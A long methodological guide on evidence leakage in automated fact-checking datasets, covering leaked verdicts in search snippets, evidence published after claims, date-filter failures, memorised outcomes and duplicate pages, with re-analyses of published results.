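Glockner and colleagues wrote two sets of patterns to find leaked evidence in MultiFC. The first set matches the web addresses of 19 fact-checking operations, such as Snopes and Full Fact. The second matches 13 kinds of wording in a snippet's title or text, including "snopes", "hoax", "rumor", "unfounded", "fact-check" and a title that starts with "False:".

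They applied the patterns to 16,244 claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. The addresses flagged 8,999 claims and the phrases flagged 9,656. Together they flagged 11,267, which the paper gives as 69.7 per cent (the counts give 69.4). Subtracting 8,999 from 11,267 leaves 2,268 claims that only the phrases flagged, so a blocklist of fact-checking sites would have missed a fifth of the flagged claims.

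The researchers then checked the patterns by hand, reading the original fact-check before judging each snippet. They counted any trace of the verification as a leak, even a neutral one. For example, an overview page headed "All claims from Person A" counts because a model may have learned that most of that person's claims are false. They also counted facts that became known only after the claim. Lu and Setiawan (2026) measured this separate problem in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, after removing evidence from fact-checking sites.

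In a sample of 100 flagged claims with 230 flagged snippets, the researchers confirmed 83.9 per cent of the snippets as leaks, and 97 of the claims had at least one. Some of the wrongly flagged snippets were from opinion pieces complaining about fake news, and others were from fact-checks of a similar claim. For example, the patterns matched a page about HIV-infected oranges from Libya to a claim about HIV-infected Cadbury chocolate eggs.

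The researchers also read the evidence for 100 false or misleading claims that the patterns had not flagged, and 32 had leaked evidence. If both samples are representative, about 77 per cent of the false or misleading claims in MultiFC have leaked evidence.

For 63 of the 100 claims in that second sample, the researchers found nothing that refuted even part of the claim. Only five had refuting evidence and no leak. Forty had evidence that supported the false claim. In 35 of these, the evidence was itself misinformation, and in the other five, the claim had since come true. A classifier that followed the evidence faithfully would therefore get many of these claims wrong.

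Builders who want to exclude leaked evidence often use similar patterns. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) describes a system that excludes well-known American fact-checking sites and any snippet containing words such as "PolitiFact", "fact-check" or "debunk". These restrictions left 667 claims with no evidence.

Deleting snippets can also create a new shortcut. In the Snopes test data that Glockner and colleagues used, 73 per cent of the claims with flagged evidence are false, compared with 56 per cent of the others. A filter would therefore shorten the evidence for false claims more often, and a classifier could learn that a short list of results means "false". To check for this, a builder can train a small model on only the number of snippets left for each claim.

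### Compare claims with and without leaked evidence

Leaked evidence matters only if the classifier uses it, so Glockner and colleagues tested whether BERT did. They trained it on the PolitiFact and Snopes claims that Hansen's group had selected. They joined each claim's snippets into one text, cut it off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and averaged the results over three random starts. They scored the test claims with flagged evidence separately from the rest.

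The table gives the PolitiFact results. The paper calls its measure micro-F1, but the scores for each label show that it is an average of the labels' F1 scores, weighted by the number of claims with each label. This average is usually close to accuracy but not equal to it.

| Input to BERT | All 2,717 claims | 2,111 claims with flagged evidence | 606 other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet text | 34.5 | 37.2 | 24.5 |
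| Snippet titles | 47.4 | 54.6 | 21.6 |
| Titles and text | 51.3 | 59.2 | 23.0 |
| Claim, titles and text | 51.9 | 59.3 | 25.9 |

With the full input, the classifier scored 59.3 on claims with flagged evidence and 25.9 on the others. Its overall score of 51.9 mostly reflects the 78 per cent of test claims that had flagged evidence. Adding the claim to the snippets improved the score on the flagged group by only 0.1.

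Much of the signal is in the titles. BERT, given only the text of the snippets, did about as well as Hansen's classifier. It did far better when it was also given the titles. The paper doesn't identify which titles were responsible, but its annotation guidelines mention overview pages with names like "All False Claims by Person A", which would reveal the exact rating. Anyone who uses an existing fact-checking dataset should run the evidence-only test on the titles alone and on the whole snippets.

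The patterns miss some leaks, so some of the 606 other claims still contain them. If the classifier also uses those leaks, the true gap is wider than the table shows.

On Snopes the gap was smaller, with full-input scores of 68.7 for the flagged group and 57.2 for the rest. Macro-F1 was lower for the flagged group, at 30.6 compared with 33.0 for the rest. The different proportions of false claims in the two groups partly explain these results.

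### Give both groups the same mix of labels

Suppose a classifier is right on 90 per cent of false claims and 30 per cent of true ones, whatever evidence it receives. If 90 per cent of the claims with leaked evidence are false, its accuracy on that group is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84 per cent. If the claims without leaked evidence are half false and half true, its accuracy on them is 60 per cent. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the different shares of false claims in the two groups, although it could easily be mistaken for strong evidence of copying.

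The correction is to apply one set of label weights to both groups. For each label y, the builder measures the recall r(y) within each group. The corrected accuracy of a group is then

A = Σ w(y) × r(y)

where the weights w(y) add up to one and are the same for both groups. In the example, weights of one half give both groups 60 per cent, and the gap disappears. The shares of each label in the whole test set usually make better weights, because equal weights, like macro-F1, give a rare label a lot of influence.

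Glockner and colleagues publish an F1 score for each label in these groups but not the recall. F1 includes precision, which depends on the mix of labels, so the correction here is only approximate. Weighting their Snopes scores by the label shares of the whole test set gives 63.4 for the flagged group and 60.6 for the other, which reduces the gap from 11.5 points to about 3. On PolitiFact, the same calculation leaves the gap at about 33 points. Most of the apparent effect on Snopes therefore comes from the label mix, while the effect on PolitiFact does not.

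The two groups can still differ even if they have the same mix of labels. Claims that several websites have discussed may be better known, or easier to judge, than other claims with the same label.

### Test the same claims with different snippets

A stronger comparison uses only claims that have both kinds of snippet, which keeps the claims and labels the same. In an appendix, Glockner and colleagues gave their evidence-only BERT only the flagged snippets for these claims, then only the unflagged ones. They also tested a claim-only version. The table shows plain accuracy, and its last row is calculated from the label counts.

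| Input | PolitiFact, 2,103 claims | Snopes, 481 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged snippets only | 57.6 | 71.9 |
| Unflagged snippets only | 25.8 | 60.5 |
| Claim only | 28.8 | 70.4 |
| Always the commonest label | 19.9 | 73.4 |

On PolitiFact, swapping the unflagged snippets for flagged ones more than doubled accuracy. F1 rose for all six labels, from 22.3 to 56.0 for "true" and from 32.1 to 68.5 for "pants on fire!". The flagged snippets must therefore contain information about the particular rating, not just signs that something is wrong with the claim. Without them, the evidence-only classifier did slightly worse than the claim-only one.

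The classifier used leaked evidence differently on Snopes. With the flagged snippets, it recognised 93.5 per cent of the false claims, up from 73.9 per cent with the unflagged ones, but only 14.0 per cent of the true claims, down from 33.3 per cent. A classifier that copied verdicts accurately would have improved on both. This one seems to have learned to answer "false" when it sees signs of a fact-check, even if the fact-checker confirmed the claim. Always answering "false" would have been more accurate.

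The test still doesn't isolate the effect of the verdict. A page about the exact claim is likely to contain more relevant facts than an ordinary search result, so flagged snippets could help a classifier that uses evidence properly. A claim can also have different numbers of flagged and unflagged snippets. One has to delete the verdict and keep the facts to distinguish copying from the use of better evidence.

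### Delete the verdict and keep the facts

Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, used PolitiFact articles instead of search results. They paid three annotators to delete every sentence that stated the verdict or interpreted the facts for the reader. The work took about three months, at 20 to 25 minutes per article, and removed 17.8 per cent of the text. The resulting dataset has 2,982 claims spread almost evenly over five labels.

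In one example, Facebook posts claimed that a photo showed a pile-up in Eminence, Indiana. The annotators removed a sentence saying the picture was mischaracterised and the remark that "this photo doesn't show it". They kept the fact that a photographer had taken the picture in Fort Worth, Texas, a year earlier. A reader can still refute the claim, but has to compare the two locations to do so.

Three small language models did much worse on the edited articles. Accuracy fell from 60 to 28 per cent for Gemma-2-9B, from 51 to 28 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45 to 34 for Mistral-7B. Always giving the same answer would score 20 per cent. The average fall in accuracy is 22 points. The paper gives this figure as the fall in macro-F1, but its own results show that macro-F1 fell by about 26 points.

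Removing the verdicts also reversed the ranking of the models, with Mistral replacing Gemma as the most accurate. A developer who chose a model by its accuracy on leaked evidence could therefore pick the wrong one for new claims.

Some of the fall may be legitimate, because the annotators also deleted reasoning that connected the facts to the claim. Shukla and colleagues excluded 18 claims that could not be settled from the remaining text. On a sample of 200 others, the three annotators' verdicts agreed well with each other and with PolitiFact's original labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). This suggests the edited text was usually enough to judge the claim, though the annotators had read the full articles while editing them and may have remembered some of the verdicts.

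Larger models lose less from the removal of the fact-checkers' commentary when they work through the evidence in steps. Shukla and colleagues built a system that breaks a claim into questions, answers each one from the article and then gives a verdict. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, its macro-F1 fell from 0.45 with the commentary to 0.38 without it. However, its score with the commentary was lower than Gemma's had been with a plain prompt.

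Results from search agents are harder to interpret. In *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024) let language models write their own search queries while checking PolitiFact claims. Search raised macro-F1 for one version of GPT-4 from 58.9 to 71.7 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the system did not rely too heavily on any one source. It could still have relied on existing verdicts, because the same ruling may appear on many websites.

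### Train a filter to recognise fact-checks

Patterns need constant updating because new fact-checking sites appear and the wording varies. In *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to do the filtering. Their dataset, CREDULE, contains 91,632 articles from 2016 to 2022, split into "fact-checked", "credible" and "unreliable" classes of similar size. They balanced the classes by year, topic and title length so that the classifier couldn't use these to predict the class.

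The filter, EVVER-Net, uses a language model to turn an article's title or full text into a vector, and a small network then predicts the class. Only evidence in the "credible" class goes on to the fact-checker. In some versions the network also receives a number based on the reliability rating that the website Media Bias/Fact Check gives the publisher. The best accuracies were as follows:

| Input | Without publisher's rating | With publisher's rating |
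|---|---|---|
| Title | 79.5 | 91.5 |
| Full text | 89.0 | 94.4 |
| No text | – | 68.5 |

The gain from the ratings is probably partly circular, because Chrysidis and colleagues assigned the classes largely by source. The credible articles come from outlets with a good reputation, and the unreliable ones include articles from 244 sites that a browser extension had labelled "bullshit". A publisher's rating is therefore almost the same information as the article's class. In real use, a reputable outlet can publish a bad article, and the rating would make the filter more likely to miss it.

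The ratings may also contribute little to finding leaks. A program that used them to identify every unreliable article and called everything else "credible" would never detect a fact-check, yet it would score 67 per cent, close to the 68.5 per cent achieved with the ratings alone. Chrysidis and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from finding leaked evidence.

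Even the text-only figures measure something narrower than leak detection. All the "fact-checked" examples come from collections of fact-checking articles, and a list of web addresses would catch many of those anyway. A trained filter would be most useful for pages like the one on Pinterest, but CREDULE has no class for ordinary pages that repeat a ruling. If a reputable newspaper reports PolitiFact's verdict, the dataset may even label the article "credible", which would train the filter to let it through. The filter also doesn't take the claim as input, so it can't distinguish a fact-check of that claim from a fact-check of a different one, which might be good evidence.

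Chrysidis and colleagues used the text-only filter to audit existing datasets. It classed 98.5 per cent of the evidence in LIAR-PLUS as fact-checked, as expected, because that evidence comes from the rulings in PolitiFact articles. It also flagged 14.1 per cent of the evidence collected by web search in NewsCLIPpings+ and 35.3 per cent in VERITE, two datasets of images and captions. The last two percentages are rough estimates, because the filter was given only titles and it misclassifies about a fifth of titles even on CREDULE. Some of the titles it flagged contained no verdict, such as a Snopes headline phrased as a question about whether a NASA photo shows a portal on Mars.

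The most serious finding concerns FACTIFY, a dataset in which a model must decide whether a document supports a claim, refutes it or has too little evidence to do either. The filter classed 95 per cent of the "refute" documents as fact-checks, but only 6.4 per cent of the others. The dataset's creators took the "refute" documents from fact-checking sites and the rest from news outlets. By these figures, a program that ignored the claim and answered "refute" whenever the filter classed a document as a fact-check would separate "refute" from the other labels with 94 per cent accuracy.

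Chrysidis and colleagues did not test how the filter affects a fact-checker's verdicts. They expect removing leaked evidence to lower accuracy and removing unreliable evidence to raise it, with the two effects partly cancelling out. A builder who tries the filter should remove each kind of evidence separately, because an unchanged score after removing both could result from two large, opposite effects.

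### Decide whether the system may use fact-checks

Researchers disagree about whether to exclude existing fact-checks. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, observes that fact-checking research treats their use as "cheating", although misleading claims often recur and earlier fact-checks are highly effective against them. He recommends that AI agents consult a database of fact-checks to protect themselves from false information online. Glockner and colleagues also consider existing fact-checks highly valuable for spotting claims that someone has already checked, but object to using them when testing whether a system can refute new misinformation.

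*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for using existing fact-checks. The researchers tested 15 language models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims, with six possible ratings. Standard models without retrieval had a macro-F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and built-in web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact articles raised macro-F1 by 233 per cent on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

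Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the database covered almost all the claims in the test. The score of 0.90 therefore shows that the system can find the right fact-check and report its rating. That is useful to someone who receives an old rumour in a chat group, but the score doesn't show how the system would handle a claim that nobody has checked.

In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) delete the sentences in fact-checks that state a verdict and keep those that link to a source the fact-checker lists. A language model then rewrites each remaining sentence so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name. They did this for 13,106 PolitiFact articles, so that the evidence would be available for later or reworded claims. Supplying this evidence raised macro-F1 by 10 to 20 points over their baseline.

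In that test, however, each model received the evidence from a fact-check of the claim it was judging. Even without a stated verdict, that evidence reflected a journalist's decision about which facts mattered, and making that decision is much of the work of checking a new claim. A fairer test of reuse would withhold that fact-check and supply only evidence from fact-checks of other claims.

A system that warns people about rumours still in circulation should use existing fact-checks, and a test that excludes them would understate its value. If the system has to judge claims before a professional does, the test should exclude fact-checks and pages that repeat their rulings. A system that does both jobs needs two scores, because a single average depends on the share of test claims with leaked evidence. On PolitiFact claims, Glockner and colleagues report a score of 59.3 with leaked evidence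 and 25.9 without it. A test set with leaked evidence for 78 per cent of claims would therefore give an average of about 52. If only 20 per cent of the claims that users submitted had such evidence, the average would be about 33.

Using a fact-check openly also requires confirming that it covers the same claim, because a verdict on one claim doesn't settle a similar one. In one MultiFC pair that the patterns got wrong, the claim was that Barack Obama had promised his stimulus would keep unemployment under 8 per cent, but the page discussed a promise of 5.7 or 6 per cent. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes a set of shared fact-checking tasks, lists finding previously verified claims separately from retrieving evidence. A system that separates these tasks can look for a matching fact-check first and show the user where the verdict came from. If it finds no match, it can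 pass the claim to a classifier that has never had verdicts to copy.

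## Remove evidence published after the claim

A search result can reveal a verdict without quoting any fact-check, because its writer knew how the matter turned out. In April 2018, a fact-checker refuted a rumour that Khloe Kardashian had given birth over Easter. Any later report of the baby's date of birth would settle the claim, even if the reporter had never heard the rumour. A classifier tested with that report could label the claim correctly, although it might have failed on the day of the claim, when no such report existed.

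Glockner and colleagues count such information as leaked evidence, but they don't reject every late page. For a claim dated 2 March 2016 that a Coca-Cola campaign included a bottle for the KKK, they accepted a snippet from 30 March because it reported the same incident accurately and mentioned neither the false claim nor its verification. A date filter would delete that snippet too, because it keeps only point-in-time evidence, meaning evidence published by the date of the claim. The method in *Time-Aware Evidence Ranking for Fact-Checking* (2020) already followed this rule.

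Later evidence can also lower a model's score. *DEFAME* (2024) discusses a claim about lab-grown chicken nuggets that Snopes had left undecided because nobody knew when the nuggets would reach the shops. Lab-grown meat has since gone on sale in some countries, so a system that reads current news may contradict the old label.

A language model may also have memorized the outcome from its training data, and filtering the search results by date does not prevent this. Choosing claims newer than the model does prevent it, but the search can still return pages published after the claim. The two problems therefore need separate tests.

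### Work out when each page appeared

Neither AVeriTeC nor QuanTemp++, a dataset of numerical claims, gives a clean publication date for every piece of evidence. In their October 2026 study, Lu and Setiawan recovered the dates themselves. For each AVeriTeC answer, they tried the live page first and used the Internet Archive's copy if necessary. They then looked for a date in this order:

1. A date in the page's address, such as 2020/10/30. The address of an archived copy begins with the time of capture, so they removed that part first.
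2. The publication date in the page's metadata, which the publisher writes into the code for search engines and other programs.
3. Any other date in the metadata or in a time tag. These are less reliable, since they may refer to a revision, for example.
4. The time of the archived copy, used only as an upper bound.

If a page had several dates, they took the earliest one from the most reliable source available. The table shows the results for 5,565 answers to claims labelled true or false.

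| Best date available | Answers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In the address | 533 | 9.6 |
| Publication metadata | 1,603 | 28.8 |
| Other date on the page | 96 | 1.7 |
| Archive time only | 2,252 | 40.5 |
| None | 1,081 | 19.4 |

An archived copy from 3 May shows that the page existed by that date. That is enough to accept the page for a claim made on 10 May, but it doesn't show whether the page existed before a claim made on 20 April. AVeriTeC archived its pages while the dataset was being built, usually well after the claims were made, so these copies rarely help. A dataset builder can get a tighter bound on the publication date by looking up the archive's earliest copy of each page.

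Of the 2,232 answers with a date from one of the first three sources, 419 (18.8 per cent) came from pages published after the claim. AVeriTeC was supposed to exclude such pages, but its date limit applied to the annotators' search tool, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues preferred annotators to use documents linked from the fact-check. If annotators couldn't find the date of the claim, they used the date of the fact-check, which can be several days later. Some late pages may therefore have been legitimately available to the fact-checker. The right cutoff depends on whether the system is meant to judge a claim as it is made or to help someone who will spend a week on it.

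The recovered dates will contain errors, and Lu and Setiawan did not check a sample by hand. Taking the earliest date also means that an article published in March and rewritten in June counts as a March article.

### Decide what to do with undated pages

The strict rule, which Lu and Setiawan followed, is to drop any page without proof that it existed by the date of the claim. Wang and colleagues apply a similar rule in OpenFC, both to search results and to pages the agent asks to open directly.

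Filtering by date can remove most of the evidence. Lu and Setiawan gave their model up to five answers per claim, and on AVeriTeC the filter removed 68 per cent of them. Only 7.7 per cent of all the answers came from pages known to have been published after the claim. Another 40.1 per cent came from pages with only an archived copy made after the claim, and 20.2 per cent had no date. Nearly nine-tenths of the removed answers might therefore have been available when the claim was made. The filter also removes some kinds of source more than others, because social media posts and paywalled pages often have no date that a program can read.

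For their main comparison, Lu and Setiawan sorted the claims by date and set aside the newest as a test set. Of the remaining 2,513 claims, 1,361 (54 per cent) had no point-in-time evidence. The dataset has only about two answers per claim, so a filter that rejects two-thirds of the answers will often leave none, even when someone had already published relevant evidence.

It helps to also run a lenient filter that drops only the pages known to be late. The strict filter may lower the score by removing good evidence, and the lenient one may raise it by letting late pages through. If both give similar scores, the undated pages probably matter little. The builder should also report how many claims have no evidence left under each filter.

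### Compare verdicts with and without later evidence

Lu and Setiawan asked Qwen3-14B, a language model with no extra training for the task, to label each claim "supported" or "refuted". Its accuracy was 0.753 with no evidence, 0.782 with point-in-time evidence, and 0.844 when later and undated evidence was also allowed. The gap between the last two scores is 6.3 points before rounding.

| Claims | Number | Accuracy, point-in-time evidence | Accuracy, all evidence | Gap in points |
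|---|---|---|---|---|
| No point-in-time evidence | 1,361 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 9.0 |
| Some point-in-time evidence | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 0.782 | 0.844 | 6.3 |

For the claims in the first row, the model had nothing to read in the point-in-time condition, so the gap reflects both the benefit of hindsight and that of having any evidence. To separate the two, Lu and Setiawan measured the gap on only the 1,152 claims with evidence in both conditions. It was 3.1 points, which they attribute to strict hindsight.

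The 3.1 points are the gap within 46 per cent of the claims, so they contribute about 1.4 points to the overall 6.3. The paper's introduction makes it easy to mistake them for about half of the total. The other 4.9 points come from the claims in the first row, and the experiment can't show how much of that is hindsight.

Lu and Setiawan call 3.1 points an upper bound because the strict filter also removed early evidence that they couldn't date. This is reasonable for the 1,152 claims if the accepted dates are right. But if a page with an early date contains later additions, both conditions include hindsight and the gap will be too small. A cleaner experiment would delete the answers known to be late in one run and the same number of early answers in another, so that both runs have the same amount of evidence.

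On QuanTemp++, the accuracy gap was 0.05 points. V, Prabhu and Anand (2025, *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*) collected the dataset's evidence with Google's "before:" filter, which is meant to return only pages older than a given date, and blocked more than 150 fact-checking domains. About 91 per cent of the evidence that Lu and Setiawan gave the model passed their own date check, and 70 per cent of the claims had identical evidence in both conditions, so a large gap was very unlikely.

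An earlier experiment compared date limits with a ban on fact-checking sites. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*, trained a classifier to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, using summaries of pages found through Bing. They always excluded PolitiFact itself. On 200 test claims, the results were:

| Pages allowed | Accuracy (%) |
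|---|---|
| Any date, any other site | 49.0 |
| Any date, no fact-checking sites | 33.5 |
| Before the claim, any other site | 33.5 |
| Before the claim, no fact-checking sites | 33.0 |
| None (claim only) | 25.5 |

After the researchers blocked fact-checking sites, adding the date limit lowered accuracy by only half a point, or one claim. On another 200 claims used for development, it raised accuracy from 37.5 to 40.5 per cent. Most of the advantage of pages published after the claim therefore seems to have come from fact-checks. But 200 claims are too few to rule out an effect of three points, and a search engine's date limit may not exclude every later page.

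### Check what a search engine's date filter lets through

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each of 393 questions, they searched Google for pages dated before the day the question opened and fetched about 100. They did the same with DuckDuckGo's date filter, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions. A language model then scored each page for later information relevant to the answer.

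| Result | Google (%) | DuckDuckGo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly suggested the answer | 71.0 | 81.2 |
| Questions with at least one page that stated the answer | 41.0 | 54.8 |

The scoring model agreed exactly with human annotators on 76 per cent of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

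Later information got into the search results in several ways. For a question about North Korean missile launches with a cutoff in November 2021, Google returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Another result was an article published in 2016, but a "related articles" box beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some pages gave the wrong date. One listed its last update as 2020 but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the date on the page would not have caught it. The absence of an event can also reveal the answer. If the question is whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, a timeline of their relations that runs to 2025 and lists no war answers it.

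These rates can't be applied directly to fact-checking. Forecasting questions are about the future, while many claims are about the past, and a system that reads ten snippets sees far less text than one that reads 100 full pages. The rates also vary with the age of the question. On Google, 46 per cent of pages contained later information for cutoffs in 2021, compared with 27 per cent for cutoffs in 2025, since recent pages have had less time to change.

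El Lahib and colleagues also measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. A language model scored 0.242 with pages free of later information and 0.108 with pages that strongly suggested or stated the answer. All 93 questions in this test had at least one page that stated the answer, so the difference does not measure the average effect of using a date filter.

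Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, ruled out memory as the cause by using 827 questions resolved after the training cutoffs of all three models they tested. They split each model's explanation into individual statements and weighted each one by how much it changed the prediction. Statements containing later information carried at most 0.6 per cent of the weight without search, and between 16.7 and 18.5 per cent with date-filtered search.

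These results make the tiny gap on QuanTemp++ less reassuring. Lu and Setiawan took many of the page dates from the search results that came with the dataset. If Google had wrongly dated a page from after the claim as earlier, the page could have passed both the original filter and their check, leaving the same later evidence in both conditions.

Even when dates are accurate, a page that passes the date filter can still have been found with the benefit of hindsight. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. They suspect that today's ranking favours old pages that later events made important. QuanTemp++ has a related weakness, because V and colleagues generated its search queries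 from the fact-checkers' own explanations.

The best way to handle pages altered after the claim is probably to read the last copy archived before it, though El Lahib and colleagues, who recommend frozen copies, did not test them. A language model can also check each page for later facts and filter out those that contain them. After such filtering, an audit in *OracleProto* (2026) still found later facts in 137 of 10,000 remaining results. If leaks were independent of one another, a system reading ten results per claim would see at least one leak for about 13 per cent of claims. The filter also removed permissible material, such as announcements of scheduled events, but the audit did not measure how much. This is hard to avoid because, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains, a future date in a text may refer to something that has happened or something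 only planned.

Deleting an updated page can make the system look more accurate than it is. Paleka and colleagues note that the page's original version may have supported the wrong answer, in which case the filter removes evidence that would have misled the system at the time.

### Mask names to look for memorised outcomes

To test whether Qwen3-14B had memorized the outcomes of claims, Lu and Setiawan gave it the claims without any evidence, then again with names, places, dates and similar details replaced by placeholders. They reasoned that masking these details should barely change the verdicts of a model that relies on a claim's content, but should make a model that has memorized the outcome less accurate. Of the 2,554 claims that contained such details, 819 were true and 1,735 were false.

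| Measure | Original | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 |
| Recall on true claims | 0.421 | 0.131 |
| Recall on false claims | 0.846 | 0.937 |

Accuracy fell by only 3 points because the model answered "false" more often. It correctly labeled about 238 fewer true claims but about 158 more false claims, a net loss of 80 correct answers. On the masked claims, it was no more accurate than a model that always answers "false".

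Masking also removes information that anyone would need to judge the claim. One true claim was that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19. The masking program replaced Russia with a placeholder for a place and mistook COVID-19 for a person, so the claim became that some place had developed a vaccine to fight some person. The probability the model gave to "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00. A low probability is reasonable for that sentence, whether or not the model had memorized the news.

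Lu and Setiawan therefore ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training data end in 2017, before 97.5 per cent of the claims. Its recall on true claims rose from 0.394 to 0.686 after masking. They conclude that lost information can't explain the fall in Qwen's recall, and that most of the fall comes from remembered outcomes. Recall on true claims also fell for a second recent model, phi-4, from 0.277 to 0.039.

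GPT-2-XL is a poor control, however, because it is much weaker as well as older. Its accuracy on the original claims was 0.606, below the 0.679 from always answering "false". A model this weak can barely use the names, so removing them can't reduce its accuracy much. Its recall rose because the placeholders made it answer "true" more often for both true and false claims.

The researchers tried to correct for such shifts by comparing true and false claims. Masking lowered Qwen's average probability of "true" by 0.279 for true claims and 0.089 for false ones, while GPT-2-XL's change was almost the same for both groups. Qwen therefore didn't drift uniformly towards "false", but the gap doesn't show that it had memorised outcomes. General knowledge about Russia or its vaccine research would also help it recognise a true claim, and masking would remove that help too.

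In a finance study with a better control, *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to predict credit-rating downgrades from transcripts of company conference calls. The calls took place after the model's training cutoff, so it couldn't have memorised the later downgrades. Masking the transcripts still made its predictions worse. In their example, an announcement of 10,000 layoffs may be a sign of distress at a struggling retailer but of discipline at a profitable technology firm, and the two announcements look the same once the name and number are masked.

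Masking can also help. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) concludes that GPT-3.5's knowledge of a company interfered with its reading of news headlines, and that this harm outweighed any benefit from remembering what happened next.

The same design would suit fact-checking. A builder could mask two sets of claims on similar topics, one older than the model and one newer, and compare how much recall falls on each. If it falls equally on both, memorised outcomes are probably not the main cause. Lu and Setiawan note that no dataset yet offers dated evidence for claims newer than current models. The masking test doesn't use evidence, though, so recent claims with verdicts would be enough. For the newer set, the model's release date is a safer boundary than its stated training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues got a version of GPT-4o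 with a stated cutoff of October 2023 to describe a meeting held that November, although they acknowledge that it may have guessed the date from earlier reports.

Lu and Setiawan also tried to make a classifier rely less on remembered outcomes. They trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal representation of each claim and its evidence, and measured how well that representation predicted a short description of what had happened, beyond what the evidence revealed. Shrinking the representation from eight numbers to two cut this measure from 0.168 to 0.046, while macro-F1 fell from 0.607 to 0.577. Directly penalizing the outcome information during training worked less well. Many outcome descriptions contained negations or verdict-like words, more often for false claims, so the measure partly reflected the label itself.

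With its full-width representation, this classifier hardly reacted to later evidence, apparently because it made little use of any evidence. Narrowing the representation to two numbers raised the effect of later evidence on recall for true claims from 1.5 to 5.4 points, although results varied too much between training runs for the exact figures to be reliable. A builder who finds no difference in results between early and late evidence should therefore first check that the classifier uses the evidence at all, and repeat the comparison after any change that makes it rely less on memory.

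## Measure the effect of irrelevant, false and conflicting pages

Search results can still mislead a classifier even if they contain no fact-checks or late pages. A search engine returns pages that match the query, but they may be irrelevant, false, copied from one another or in real disagreement. A builder can measure the effect by changing the evidence and rerunning the same model.

### What the results can contain

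Many search results are on the right topic but irrelevant to the claim, partly because retrieval systems rank pages higher when they repeat the subject's name. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) tested systems that turn the query and each text into vectors and rank the texts by similarity. Each comparison used two texts that shared an evidence sentence. One added two sentences that named the query's main subject without giving the answer, and the other added two sentences that mentioned neither the subject nor the answer. The systems gave higher scores to the text that repeated the name. A classifier that reads such pages may use word overlap as a shortcut, treating a page as support because it shares many words with the claim.

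Other pages repeat the falsehood, as many of the search results in MultiFC do. A language model may label a claim true because a page agrees with it. A classifier trained mostly on false claims may instead learn to label a claim false when a page closely agrees with it. In both cases, the verdict doesn't depend on where the page got its information.

Several search results may be copies of one report, such as a news agency story or a viral post. The shortcut is to count pages and side with the majority. Siding with the majority often gives the right answer when the pages are independent, so the shortcut is hard to notice in ordinary testing.

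Reliable pages may disagree, perhaps because they use different definitions or cover different periods. A model can follow whichever page comes first instead of weighing them. If the dataset has a label for conflicting evidence, a classifier may also learn to apply it whenever the pages contain both a statement and a denial, even if the statement is a baseless rumour.

### Count the pages, then merge the copies

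Suppose a local news site falsely reports that a town's tap water contains a pesticide. A search for the claim returns ten results. Seven are copies of the report, two are about water bills, and one is the laboratory's correction, which explains that the contaminated sample came from another town.

Seven pages support the claim, one opposes it and two take no position, so counting pages gives the verdict "supported". Merging the copies leaves one report for the claim and one against, which is a tie.

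A small calculation shows how much difference the copies make. Assume that the claim is as likely to be true as false before the search, and that any single report is right 70 per cent of the time. If the seven reports were independent, the odds in favour of the claim would be

(0.7/0.3)⁷ × (0.3/0.7) = (7/3)⁶ ≈ 161 to 1

which is a probability of over 99 per cent. But the copies are all right or all wrong together, so they should count as one report. The odds are then 1 to 1, and the probability is 50 per cent.

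Merging removes the false confidence but doesn't show whether the claim is true. Both counts would have been the same if the original report had been accurate and the laboratory had mixed up its records. To decide between the report and the laboratory's records, a reader has to check the evidence behind each, such as the label on the sample.

A program that merges pages by matching their text can also make mistakes. If seven reporters had each read the laboratory's records and described them in similar words, it might merge seven independent reports into one. It might also miss a reworded copy. It is safer to group pages by the source they cite, where they cite one, and to use similar wording only as a warning sign.

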